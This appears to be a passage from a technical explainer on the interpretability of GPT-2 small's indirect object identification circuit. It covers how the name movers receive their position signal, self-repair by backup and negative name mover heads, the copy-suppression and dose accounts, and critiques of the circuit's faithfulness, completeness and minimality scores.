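This suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". To test this without relying on the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 from other prompts and inserted them into the original run. They measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale from 0% (those outputs set to zero) to 100% (no change).

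In one version, the other prompts had different names, extra text at the start, and extra text between S1 and S2. Only the side of "and" stayed the same, and 93% of the logit difference remained. In the other version, the only change was that "alongside" replaced "and", and only 43% remained. Changing one word reduced the logit difference far more than the three larger changes together, which is hard to explain if the signal encodes distance. This also counts against the signal meaning "second name in the sentence", since "alongside" doesn't change the order of the names.

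Given the 43%, "and" isn't the whole explanation, unless the model treats "alongside" partly like "and". The test also covers only the layers with induction heads. The duplicate token heads are in layers 0 and 3, so they may carry a different kind of position information.

The finding fits well with where the induction heads attend. In "John and Mary … John", the token after the first "John" is "and", while in "Mary and John went … John" it is "went". An induction head at the second "John" attends to that token and could get the first "John"'s position relative to "and" from it. This would help explain how heads that normally continue a repeated pattern can supply a position signal, although Kissane and colleagues' two tests don't establish this mechanism.

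Kissane and colleagues also offer a clue about why head 5.5 is in the circuit when 5.1, another induction head in the same layer, is not. On random text, 5.5 attends strongly to the expected next token after a match of one token, while 5.1 does so only after a match of two or more. In most IOI prompts, only the token "John" matches, because the word before it is different the second time.

### How the signal reaches the name movers

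Path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, but it did not show which part of the S-inhibition heads' output causes the change. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the weights of the receiving head to look for that part.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, splits a head's QK matrix into 64 simpler pieces. Each piece pairs one direction in the residual stream at END with one direction at the position that END might attend to, and the attention score is the sum of the 64 pieces' contributions. Franco and Crovella found that when a head attends strongly to a token, at most about 20 pieces usually account for the score, and often only two or three do.

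The number of pieces a head uses varies with its role. The previous token head 4.11 relies mainly on one, which makes sense if a single direction is enough to detect that two tokens are neighbors. The S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six. The duplicate token head 3.0 uses a wide range, as expected of a head that has to compare two tokens in full to see whether they match.

Once the relevant directions are known, a researcher can measure how much each earlier head writes along them, using one run of the model and no ABC prompts. If each head's full output is counted, many earlier heads seem to contribute to the name movers' attention. When only the part along these directions is counted, 8.6 stands out as a source for both 9.9 and 10.0, and 7.3 and 7.9 also show up for 9.9. These are three of the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found by intervention.

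Franco and Crovella then changed only these components. Removing one typically changed the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1%, but it lowered the logit difference for almost every connection they tested. Adding more of the same component raised the logit difference. The signal that directs the name movers is therefore a very small part of the residual stream.

Franco and Crovella also analyzed the name movers' keys, which the original search had skipped. They found that the key-side directions head 9.9 uses cleanly separate names from other words, and that heads very early in the model add important parts of this signal. This fits the original team's assumption that the key at "Mary" holds little information about the task, because "Mary" would be recognizable as a name in any sentence. But a full account of how the model picks a name would need to include this step.

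Franco and Crovella traced back from the three name movers over 256 prompts and found several active heads that aren't in the published circuit. Head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds into heads 4.11 and 8.6. Head 4.3 attends to the final preposition and the word before it. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the remaining heads were in the published circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit.

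The extra heads don't necessarily mean that either analysis is wrong. Patching from ABC prompts mostly leaves out heads that contribute only grammatical information, as Wang and colleagues intended it to. Franco and Crovella's method doesn't compare prompts, so it includes those heads.

### The same heads in other tasks

The class names describe only what the heads do on IOI prompts. Kissane and colleagues examined the features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 that might have a single role, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. For instance, head 10.2, a backup name mover, also helps to copy digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and complete web addresses.

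Some of the roles carry over to other tasks, though. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied how a larger GPT-2 model answers questions about the color of one of several objects. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as for IOI, but the inhibition heads were largely inactive, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers made the inactive parts behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

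This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than another success on IOI prompts would be, because the intervention relied on an understanding of what inhibition does and worked on a task that was not used to find the circuit. *Talking Heads* (2024), which studies how the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small communicate with head 9.9, describes a similarly general mechanism in which mover heads copy tokens from the context and inhibition heads can keep the movers from attending to certain tokens.

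### A prediction from the circuit

If the model assigns "John" a lower probability because the name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should make it make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about the indirect object, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". As a control, they put the subject's name in the added sentence instead ("John was tired"), so "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

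| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

As predicted, an extra "Mary" made the model prefer the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. In the control, an extra "John" made the model slightly more accurate, so the extra sentence itself did not cause the errors.

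But the model still ranked "Mary" above "John" on more than three-quarters of the altered prompts. If it followed the three-step procedure exactly, it would do no better than chance, so it must have some other way to tell the two names apart. The S-inhibition heads may attend mainly to the most recent subject, which would still be "John", but the team did not investigate this. They did observe that these heads also attend to the second "Mary". This pattern never arises in ordinary IOI or ABC prompts, so their analysis doesn't cover it.

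Wang and colleagues also make only a modest claim about how well the test shows that the circuit is useful. One of them thought of the altered prompts in about an hour, but they acknowledge that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them with enough effort, without knowing the circuit.

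## Why did removing the name movers barely hurt the model?

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy "Mary" to the output, so removing all three should have eliminated most of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues removed them to check whether they had missed any name movers, since most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. They replaced each head's output with its average on ABC prompts, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2 from its original 3.56.

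The team then repeated its path patching on the model with the name movers removed and found other heads writing "Mary" to the output. Researchers call this self-repair, although the model's weights stay the same. Later heads compute different outputs within a single run because the residual stream they read is different.

### The backup name movers

The heads that raised the logit difference after the knockout included some S-inhibition heads and a number of heads outside the known classes. From the latter, the team kept the eight whose direct effect on the logit difference exceeded 2%, and called them backup name movers. It describes this choice as arbitrary and reports that a different selection would not change the circuit's behavior much. In the intact model, the eight behave in four different ways:

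| Heads | Behavior in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

The published descriptions of 9.7 disagree. The main text describes it as copying the second "John", which would hurt the right answer, while the appendix says it writes against the name, which would help. Head 11.2 is also odd, because it favors "John" in the intact model but was listed for favoring "Mary" after the knockout. Its output presumably changes a lot after the knockout, but the team did not study these heads closely.

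Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any single part. They did not test this idea. They also pointed out that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that heads with different jobs across all text can look redundant on one narrow task.

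Backup heads and name movers are not sharply distinct. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the task had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

### How much of the repair comes from the backups

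Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout and added up what each group of heads wrote directly to the logit difference, before and after:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

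The last row is not the sum of the others, because parts of the model other than attention heads also contribute.

The three name movers' direct contribution was nearly as large as the whole logit difference, yet removing them reduced that difference by only 0.28. Measuring their importance by the effect of removing them would therefore underestimate it about ninefold.

Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, compared with the original team's 5%. They used zero ablation, which removes more of a head's output than the original team's mean ablation. They also relied mainly on one template with the indirect object always first, while the original team used 15 templates with the names in both orders. Either difference could explain the gap. The figure also varies between runs. In another of their experiments, removing the name movers reduced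 the logit difference by 0.23 from 2.58, or 9%.

The table also shows that the eight backups account for only about half of the repair. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, which together opposed the right answer before the knockout and supported it afterwards. These include the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Wang and colleagues had already seen that both became less harmful after the knockout and that 10.7 started to help.

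### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Suppose the model reads "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again, because words that have occurred once often recur. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The head suppresses tokens that the model is already predicting and that occur earlier in the text.

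Part of the evidence comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues fed the head's QK matrix a query that represented a prediction of one token, and compared the attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. For about 96% of predicted tokens, the predicted token itself got the highest score. They then used the OV matrix to calculate how attending to each token changes the logits. For about 85% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most.

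To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does and ran the model on web text. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's next-word probabilities, or 45% when measured by the size of the change in prediction error at each word. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though head 10.7 scored highest. The explanation captures the head's main role, but it is probably less exact than the 76.9% figure suggests.

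In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", and 10.7 responds by attending to "Mary" and lowering its score. Without the name movers, 10.7 has much less to suppress. If the name movers add 2.5 points, say, and the negative heads subtract 1, removing the name movers loses 2.5 points but restores 1, for a net drop of 1.5.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from ABC prompts. Head 10.7 normally attends much more to "Mary" than to the first "John", but after the change the gap in attention weight was only 0.08. For head 11.10 it was 0.0006. They also ablated the name movers and measured each later head's share of the total rise in direct contribution. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. This fits well with the table above, where heads other than the backups supply about half.

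It is less clear why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions. Wang and colleagues suggested hedging, and McDougall and colleagues found some support for this: head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so. They caution that the head may have formed for another reason, such as correcting early layers that copy words too readily. Chhabra and colleagues found that further training on IOI strengthened the negative heads, even over long runs, although these heads work against the right answer.

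### How the backups differ from the negative heads

Copy suppression doesn't explain the backups, which copy names instead of suppressing them. McDougall and colleagues compared how the two kinds of head respond to the name movers:

| Heads | When the name movers copy "Mary" | When the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers | Attend more to "Mary", lowering its score | Attend less, so they lower it less |
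| Backup name movers | Attend less to "Mary", so they copy it less | Attend more, so they copy it more |

Both responses to the knockout favor "Mary". The evidence for the backups comes from the weights. Using 141 names, McDougall and colleagues combined a name mover's OV matrix with a later head's QK matrix to test whether copying a name increases or decreases the later head's attention to that name. They found that the name movers' output decreases the backups' attention to the copied name.

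Researchers still don't know what the backups detect in the name movers' output. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part that directly raises the score of "Mary" from the signal reaching the later heads, most backups behaved much as before, so some other information in the output must be suppressing them. The negative heads, by contrast, respond to the part that was removed, among others.

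McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, a family of open language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for that part of self-repair. It may still help explain the backup name movers, which work differently and which the Pythia result doesn't test. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without dropout and then remove the name movers from each.

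### Self-repair in other models

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger model than GPT-2 small, and named it the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts that this compensation involved late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to layer norm and partly to a small number of late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head, but do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

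Layer norm can produce repair even without backups. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one large contribution increases the effect of every remaining one. This seems to be a minor factor on the IOI task. When Gong and colleagues fixed the layer norms' scaling at its values from the intact model during the knockout, the backups' effect still grew about 80% as much.

### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

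Researchers usually look for important heads by changing one at a time in an otherwise intact model. A simplified case shows why this can miss a backup completely. Suppose one name mover adds 3 points for "Mary", and one backup supplies those 3 points only if the name mover is missing:

| Name mover | Backup | Points for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 3 |
| Present | Removed | 3 |
| Removed | Present | 3 |
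| Removed | Removed | 0 |

While the name mover is present, removing the backup or slightly changing its output has no effect, and the same is true of a head with no role in the task. Gong and colleagues proved that the two heads can be identical in their activations, in the model's sensitivity to small changes in those activations, and in the effect of removing each head alone. A score computed from only those three things would then be the same for the backup and the irrelevant head.

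Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head twice:

```
score = (effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone)
        − (effect of removing it while they are present)
```

In the simplified case, the backup scores 3 − 0 = 3 and an irrelevant head scores 0. A head that is equally important in both conditions also scores 0, so the method picks out heads whose importance has grown. For the real model, Gong and colleagues measured the effect on the scores of all possible next tokens, giving likely tokens more weight. Researchers therefore don't have to specify that "Mary" is the right answer, although they do have to supply the list of name movers.

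GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like the simplified case. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately. Conditional co-ablation ranked the eight known backups among the 141 candidate heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best standard importance score from the intact model reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ROC-AUC for conditional co-ablation fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

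Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the method's top eight heads were among the eight known backups, though some of the others may be real backups that missed the original 2% cutoff. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their behavior after a knockout. Simply ranking heads by how much the knockout changes their direct effect on the logit difference is close to that original procedure, and it scores slightly higher, at 0.971.

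To avoid this problem, Gong and colleagues assembled another reference list using only measurements from the intact model. It contained three of the original eight heads plus 11.1 and 11.6, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on it. This is better evidence that the method finds heads with a real backup role.

The backups can also be detected in the intact model. Ranking heads by how much END attends to "Mary" separates the eight backups from other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. The backups give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with the size of the name movers' output gives 0.93. The 0.665 is therefore the best result only among scores that estimate how much a head matters. A researcher who already knew what a name mover's attention looks like could have found good candidates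 without removing any heads.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete. Using a form of the original team's completeness test, they removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, then compared how much the logit difference changed in each. The gap between the two changes was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the method's top eight heads. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50, and adding the original eight backups gave 0.30. Ranking heads only by their importance after the knockout gave the smallest gap, 0.18. But removing those heads changed the model's output in a way that looked much less like removing the known backups, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that the right heads have been found.

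### The dose account

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later heads were already responding to the name movers in the intact model, and that ablating the name movers reveals this response rather than switching on dormant heads. Complete removal can't distinguish the two explanations because it compares only two conditions. A head that switches on at some threshold and a head that responds gradually all along could produce the same two measurements.

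They therefore varied the strength of the signal. Each prompt has a partner with the opposite answer, which for IOI means the same sentence with the names exchanged. The researchers set the output of the main components anywhere between its values on the two prompts, and called the setting the dose. A dose of +1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is halfway, where the component favors neither answer. At each dose they measured a later component's contribution, meaning how far the model's preference for the right answer falls if that component takes its value from the partner prompt. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

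```
contribution = own part + slope × dose
```

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, during a task in which the model judges statements true or false. On true statements, the neuron's own part is −0.332 and its slope is −0.727, which gives:

| Dose | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.332 − 0.727 | −1.06 |
| +0.5 | −0.332 − 0.364 | −0.70 |
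| 0 (neutral) | −0.332 | −0.33 |
| −0.5 | −0.332 + 0.364 | +0.03 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.332 + 0.727 | +0.40 |

The neuron's contribution rises by 0.73 from the normal row to the neutral row. According to the dose account, this is because the neuron was opposing the main signal all along, and its opposition shrank in proportion to the signal. A researcher who compared only those two rows might conclude instead that the neuron had begun to compensate for the weaker signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight.

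On this view, an ordinary ablation applies a dose that the experimenter didn't choose. Mean-ablating head 9.6 or 9.9 gives a dose of about 0 for the typical pair of prompts, but the dose varies widely between pairs. For 9.6, it falls outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of cases. Zero ablation gives a different spread of doses. This may be another reason different knockouts of the name movers produce different losses.

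For the IOI test, Ahmad and colleagues varied 9.6 and 9.9 together over 300 pairs of prompts and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which are late enough to respond. Seven of the ten followed the linear law, all with negative slopes:

| Head | Original class | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
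| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No clear response |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No clear response |

Head 10.7's slope is seven times the next largest, which agrees with the copy suppression results. The curve in 11.10's response seems to come from 10.7, since the response became nearly linear once the researchers controlled 10.7 as well.

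The count of seven out of ten overstates the support for the backups. Ahmad and colleagues count 11.6 as a backup, but it isn't one of the original eight. Only four of those eight passed. Two of the others, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to 9.6 and 9.9 because they are in the same layer. The remaining two, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly changed, and they are among the four that most resemble name movers. When the researchers used a different reference point for the doses, all ten heads passed, but the line predicted new measurements less accurately.

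The tests also don't establish that the relationship is exactly linear. In the larger models, a slightly curved line predicted the intermediate doses considerably better than a straight one. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that activate when the name movers are removed, while Ahmad and colleagues describe an influence that was present from the start. The two descriptions can largely be reconciled. In the simplified case above, suppose the name mover works at a fraction q of full strength and the backup makes up the rest. The backup's contribution is then 3 − 3q, a straight line with a negative slope that reaches zero when the name mover is at full strength. A head can therefore contribute nothing in the intact model and still follow a linear law. The head's sensitivity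 to the name mover exists before the ablation, and McDougall and colleagues found signs of this sensitivity in the weights.

Gong and colleagues' own measurements also favor a gradual response. They reduced the name movers' output in quarters and measured the average loss from removing one backup head at each stage:

| Name movers' strength | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
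| Loss from removing a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The loss is already nonzero at the start and grows in nearly equal steps, with no threshold, so the real backups are only partly dormant.

The accounts differ on individual heads. Gong and colleagues present 10.6 as a clear example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found almost no response in the same head, but the experiments are not equivalent. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and counted only what 10.6 writes directly to the output. Ahmad and colleagues left 10.0 intact, and it responded to the removal. Their measure also includes effects that pass through later heads.

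Both rely on averages, so the straight lines don't rule out abrupt switches. A backup could switch on abruptly at a different threshold on each prompt, and its average over hundreds of prompts would still rise smoothly.

An experiment could settle this by weakening all three name movers in small steps, one prompt at a time, and recording each backup head's attention and output. The researcher would measure how much each backup changes over small reductions, say from 100% to 90%, and extrapolate to predict what it does when the name movers are removed completely. If the dose account is right, those predictions should be accurate for each head on each prompt. If the backups instead switch on, their attention and output should barely change at first and then jump.

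## How well did the circuit do on its authors' tests, and do the scores hold?

After finding the backup heads, Wang and colleagues knew that a set of heads could do the task well and still leave out parts that the model uses. They therefore scored their circuit on three criteria, all based on one measurement, F. To compute F for a set of heads, they replaced the output of every other attention head with its average on ABC prompts, ran the model, and took the mean logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without the heads in a set K.

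```
faithfulness:  |F(M) − F(C)|                   small
completeness:  |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|           small for every set K of circuit heads
minimality:    |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|   large for at least one K, for each head v
```

### Faithfulness

The circuit alone had a mean logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. That corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1, compared with about 35 to 1 for the full model.

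Other figures for the same quantity differ from this one. An appendix table of the effects of removing individual heads starts from a circuit score of 2.62, only 74% of 3.56. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the original gap as 0.2, not 0.46. The numbers may come from different versions of the experiment, but nobody has published an explanation.

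### Completeness

Wang and colleagues motivate the second criterion with a toy model that contains two identical sub-circuits, C1 and C2. They run in parallel, and the model gets the answer right if either one works. Suppose a right answer scores 3 and anything else scores 0:

| Proposed circuit | Heads removed (K) | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 only | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
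| C1 only | C1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C1 and C2 | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C1 and C2 | C1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C1 and C2 | C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who found only C1 would get a perfect faithfulness score. The omission shows up in the second row, where removing C1 destroys the proposed circuit but leaves the model working.

The definition covers every possible K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team tested a sample. They tried 10 random subsets, each class of heads in turn, and subsets found by a greedy search, which builds a damaging K one head at a time.

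The team considered the gaps from the random and class-by-class removals small, but the greedy search found sets whose removal left gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This 87% measures how much the circuit and the model differ, unlike the earlier 87%, which is the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps before any of these removals. The circuit is therefore not complete by the paper's own definition.

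The gap may also be too large to call "small" for one of the class removals. In the appendix table, the circuit scores 2.11 without its three name movers, while the full model loses only 5% without them and stays at about 3.4, roughly 1.3 higher. Most of that gap existed before the removal, though, because this table starts from the lower circuit score of 2.62.

### What the greedy search maximized

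The main text describes the search as choosing heads to maximize the incompleteness score, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|. The algorithm printed in the appendix does something else:

1. Start with an empty K.
2. Draw 10 random heads from those still in the circuit.
3. Add to K the one whose removal changes the circuit's own score, F(C \ K), the most.
4. Repeat.

Step 3 uses the minimality score, which doesn't involve the full model. The researchers use the incompleteness score only at the end, when they keep the 5 sets with the largest gaps from 10 runs, including sets from partway through a run.

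If the team ran the algorithm as printed, the search first looked for removals that disrupt the circuit, then checked which of them disrupt the model differently. The circuit still fails the test, because a set with a gap of 3.09 is a counterexample however it was found. But a search aimed directly at the gap might have found a larger one.

The printed rule would also explain some of what the search picked. Removing a negative name mover raises the circuit's score a lot, and the rule counts a rise the same as a fall. Head 10.7 is in three of the four sets that the team lists:

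| Set | Previous token | Induction | Name mover | Negative name mover | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 | 5.5, 5.8 | 9.6, 9.9 | None | None |
| Second | 4.11 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 8.6 (S-inhibition) |
| Third | 2.2, 4.11 | 5.5 | None | 10.7 | None |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 3.0 (duplicate token), 11.2 (backup) |

Wang and colleagues found these sets hard to interpret because each one mixes heads from several classes. But every set contains at least one previous token head and one induction head. This may mean that the full model has other ways to locate the repeated name, which the circuit lacks. Four sets are too few to establish this, and the team left the question for later work.

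### Minimality

A circuit could pass the first two tests by including far too many heads, and the whole model passes both trivially. The third criterion therefore requires every head in the circuit to matter in some situation. In the toy model, every head in C1 looks useless as long as C2 is intact, so the test has to remove other heads first.

For most heads, the team used the rest of the head's own class as K. The scores below come from their table. They are changes in logit difference, in either direction:

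| Class | Largest effect | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1: 1.30 | 3.0: 0.45 |
| Induction | 5.5: 1.15 | 5.8: 0.24 |
| Previous token | 4.11: 0.97 | 2.2: 0.44 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7: 0.94 | 11.10: 0.80 |
| S-inhibition | 8.10: 0.77 | 7.3: 0.19 |
| Backup name mover | 11.2: 0.42 | 9.0 and 11.9: 0.04 |
| Name mover | 9.9: 0.36 | 9.6: 0.20 |

All 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, which the team counted as a pass. This is a low bar, since the researchers could pick a favorable K for each head and had no estimate of how large an effect an irrelevant head would produce in the same test. Such an estimate would matter for heads 9.0 and 11.9, which changed the result by 0.04.

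A head can also pass if removing it raises the circuit's score, because the formula takes the absolute value of the change. With 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, removing name mover 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts as evidence that 9.6 belongs in the circuit. The backup and negative heads may have more than made up for its loss.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out another weakness in the test, which removes only one candidate at a time. In the paper's example, node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing either of the two spoils the answer, so both look necessary, but removing both changes nothing. The circuit with all three nodes passes all three tests, and so does A alone.

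They also note that completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, because K can be the empty set. A circuit can therefore fail the completeness test without missing anything. If it contains node A and the +1 but not the −1, its score differs from the full model's even when K is empty, and removing the +1 makes it "complete".

### The naive circuit

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit from the heads they had found first. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It leaves out the backup and negative name movers.

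This naive circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. A researcher who judged circuits by faithfulness alone would choose the smaller one and miss the backup and negative heads.

The errors probably cancel out. In the appendix table, removing the two negative name movers raises the circuit's score from 2.62 to 4.07, well above the full model's 3.56. The naive circuit leaves out those two heads, which raises its score, but it also leaves out the backups and three weaker heads, which should lower it, and its score ends up near the full model's. This resembles Niels and Iván's example, because each of the 13 missing heads passed the minimality test individually, yet dropping them all made the circuit more faithful.

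After random or class-by-class removals, the full model still worked much better than the naive circuit. So the extra 13 heads do make the circuit behave more like the model when parts are missing. But greedy search produced similarly large gaps for both circuits, so the team's hardest test didn't distinguish the better explanation from the worse one.

### The parts that nobody removed

In all these tests, the researchers knocked out only attention heads. The 12 MLPs, the layer norms and the embeddings kept running in the circuit just as in the full model. The 87% is therefore the score for 26 heads working with every MLP in GPT-2 small.

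The team tested the MLPs separately. Knocking out the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect, but knocking out every MLP except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of "John".

The model therefore needs these eleven layers as a group, even though each looks dispensable on its own. The completeness test is meant to detect this pattern, but it couldn't here because K contains only heads from the circuit and the MLPs stay active on both sides of the comparison. The result doesn't show what the MLPs contribute. They might process names or positions in a way specific to this task, or they might do general work that any prediction needs. Wang and colleagues list the role of the MLPs among the things they don't understand.

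### How the faithfulness score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the procedure. They scored the circuit by the share of the model's logit difference it recovers, which puts the original result at 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut single connections (edges) instead of whole heads' outputs (nodes) | Substantially higher |
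| Replace outputs with values from one ABC prompt instead of an average | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ablate without regard to the token positions in the circuit | Lower |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average | Substantially higher |

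Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that if the original team had used one of those, it would have trusted its circuit much less and might have included different connections.

The first row matters most, because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, whether or not the proposed explanation includes it. Miller and colleagues consider edge ablation at the specified token positions the best match for the original hypothesis. It gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that on a typical prompt the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did.

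Self-repair may be part of the reason. Cutting the links from the name movers to later heads would weaken the negative heads and strengthen the backups, and both changes would raise the score. Miller and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The last row of the table is simple arithmetic. Take two invented prompts:

| | Model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
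| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.25 | |

Wang and colleagues divide the averages, which gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 112.5%. This second method can be badly distorted by prompts on which the model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero, because it divides by that difference. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

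Their more serious finding is that the score varies widely between ordinary prompts too. Scores for even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The original faithfulness formula hides this variation because it compares two averages. The circuit overshoots or falls short of the model on many individual prompts, but it matches the model on average because these differences offset each other. In 2026, researchers examined whether the circuit fails on the same prompts as the model.

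Some of the variation may reflect real differences in what the model does. In a companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the original team reports that the full model's logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean, which they couldn't explain. They suspect that the model handles each template slightly differently, and that they found the circuit most active across all of them. The object could also matter, because "a dog" is a plausible continuation of "gave a bone to", while a person is more strongly expected after "gave a kiss to".

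### Why there may be no single right score

Miller and colleagues firmly advise testing edges if the circuit consists of edges, and respecting token positions if the circuit specifies them. They also argue that the ablation partly defines the task. If so, the other choices often have no correct option.

They show this with a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known, because a tool called Tracr compiled a written program directly into its weights, without any training. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about token positions.

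Whether that connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method. Zero ablation destroys the positional information it carries and the program fails, so the connection belongs. Resample ablation replaces that information with the information from another input of the same form. The positions are identical there, so nothing changes and the connection isn't needed. The same program on the same inputs therefore has two correct circuits, and a researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

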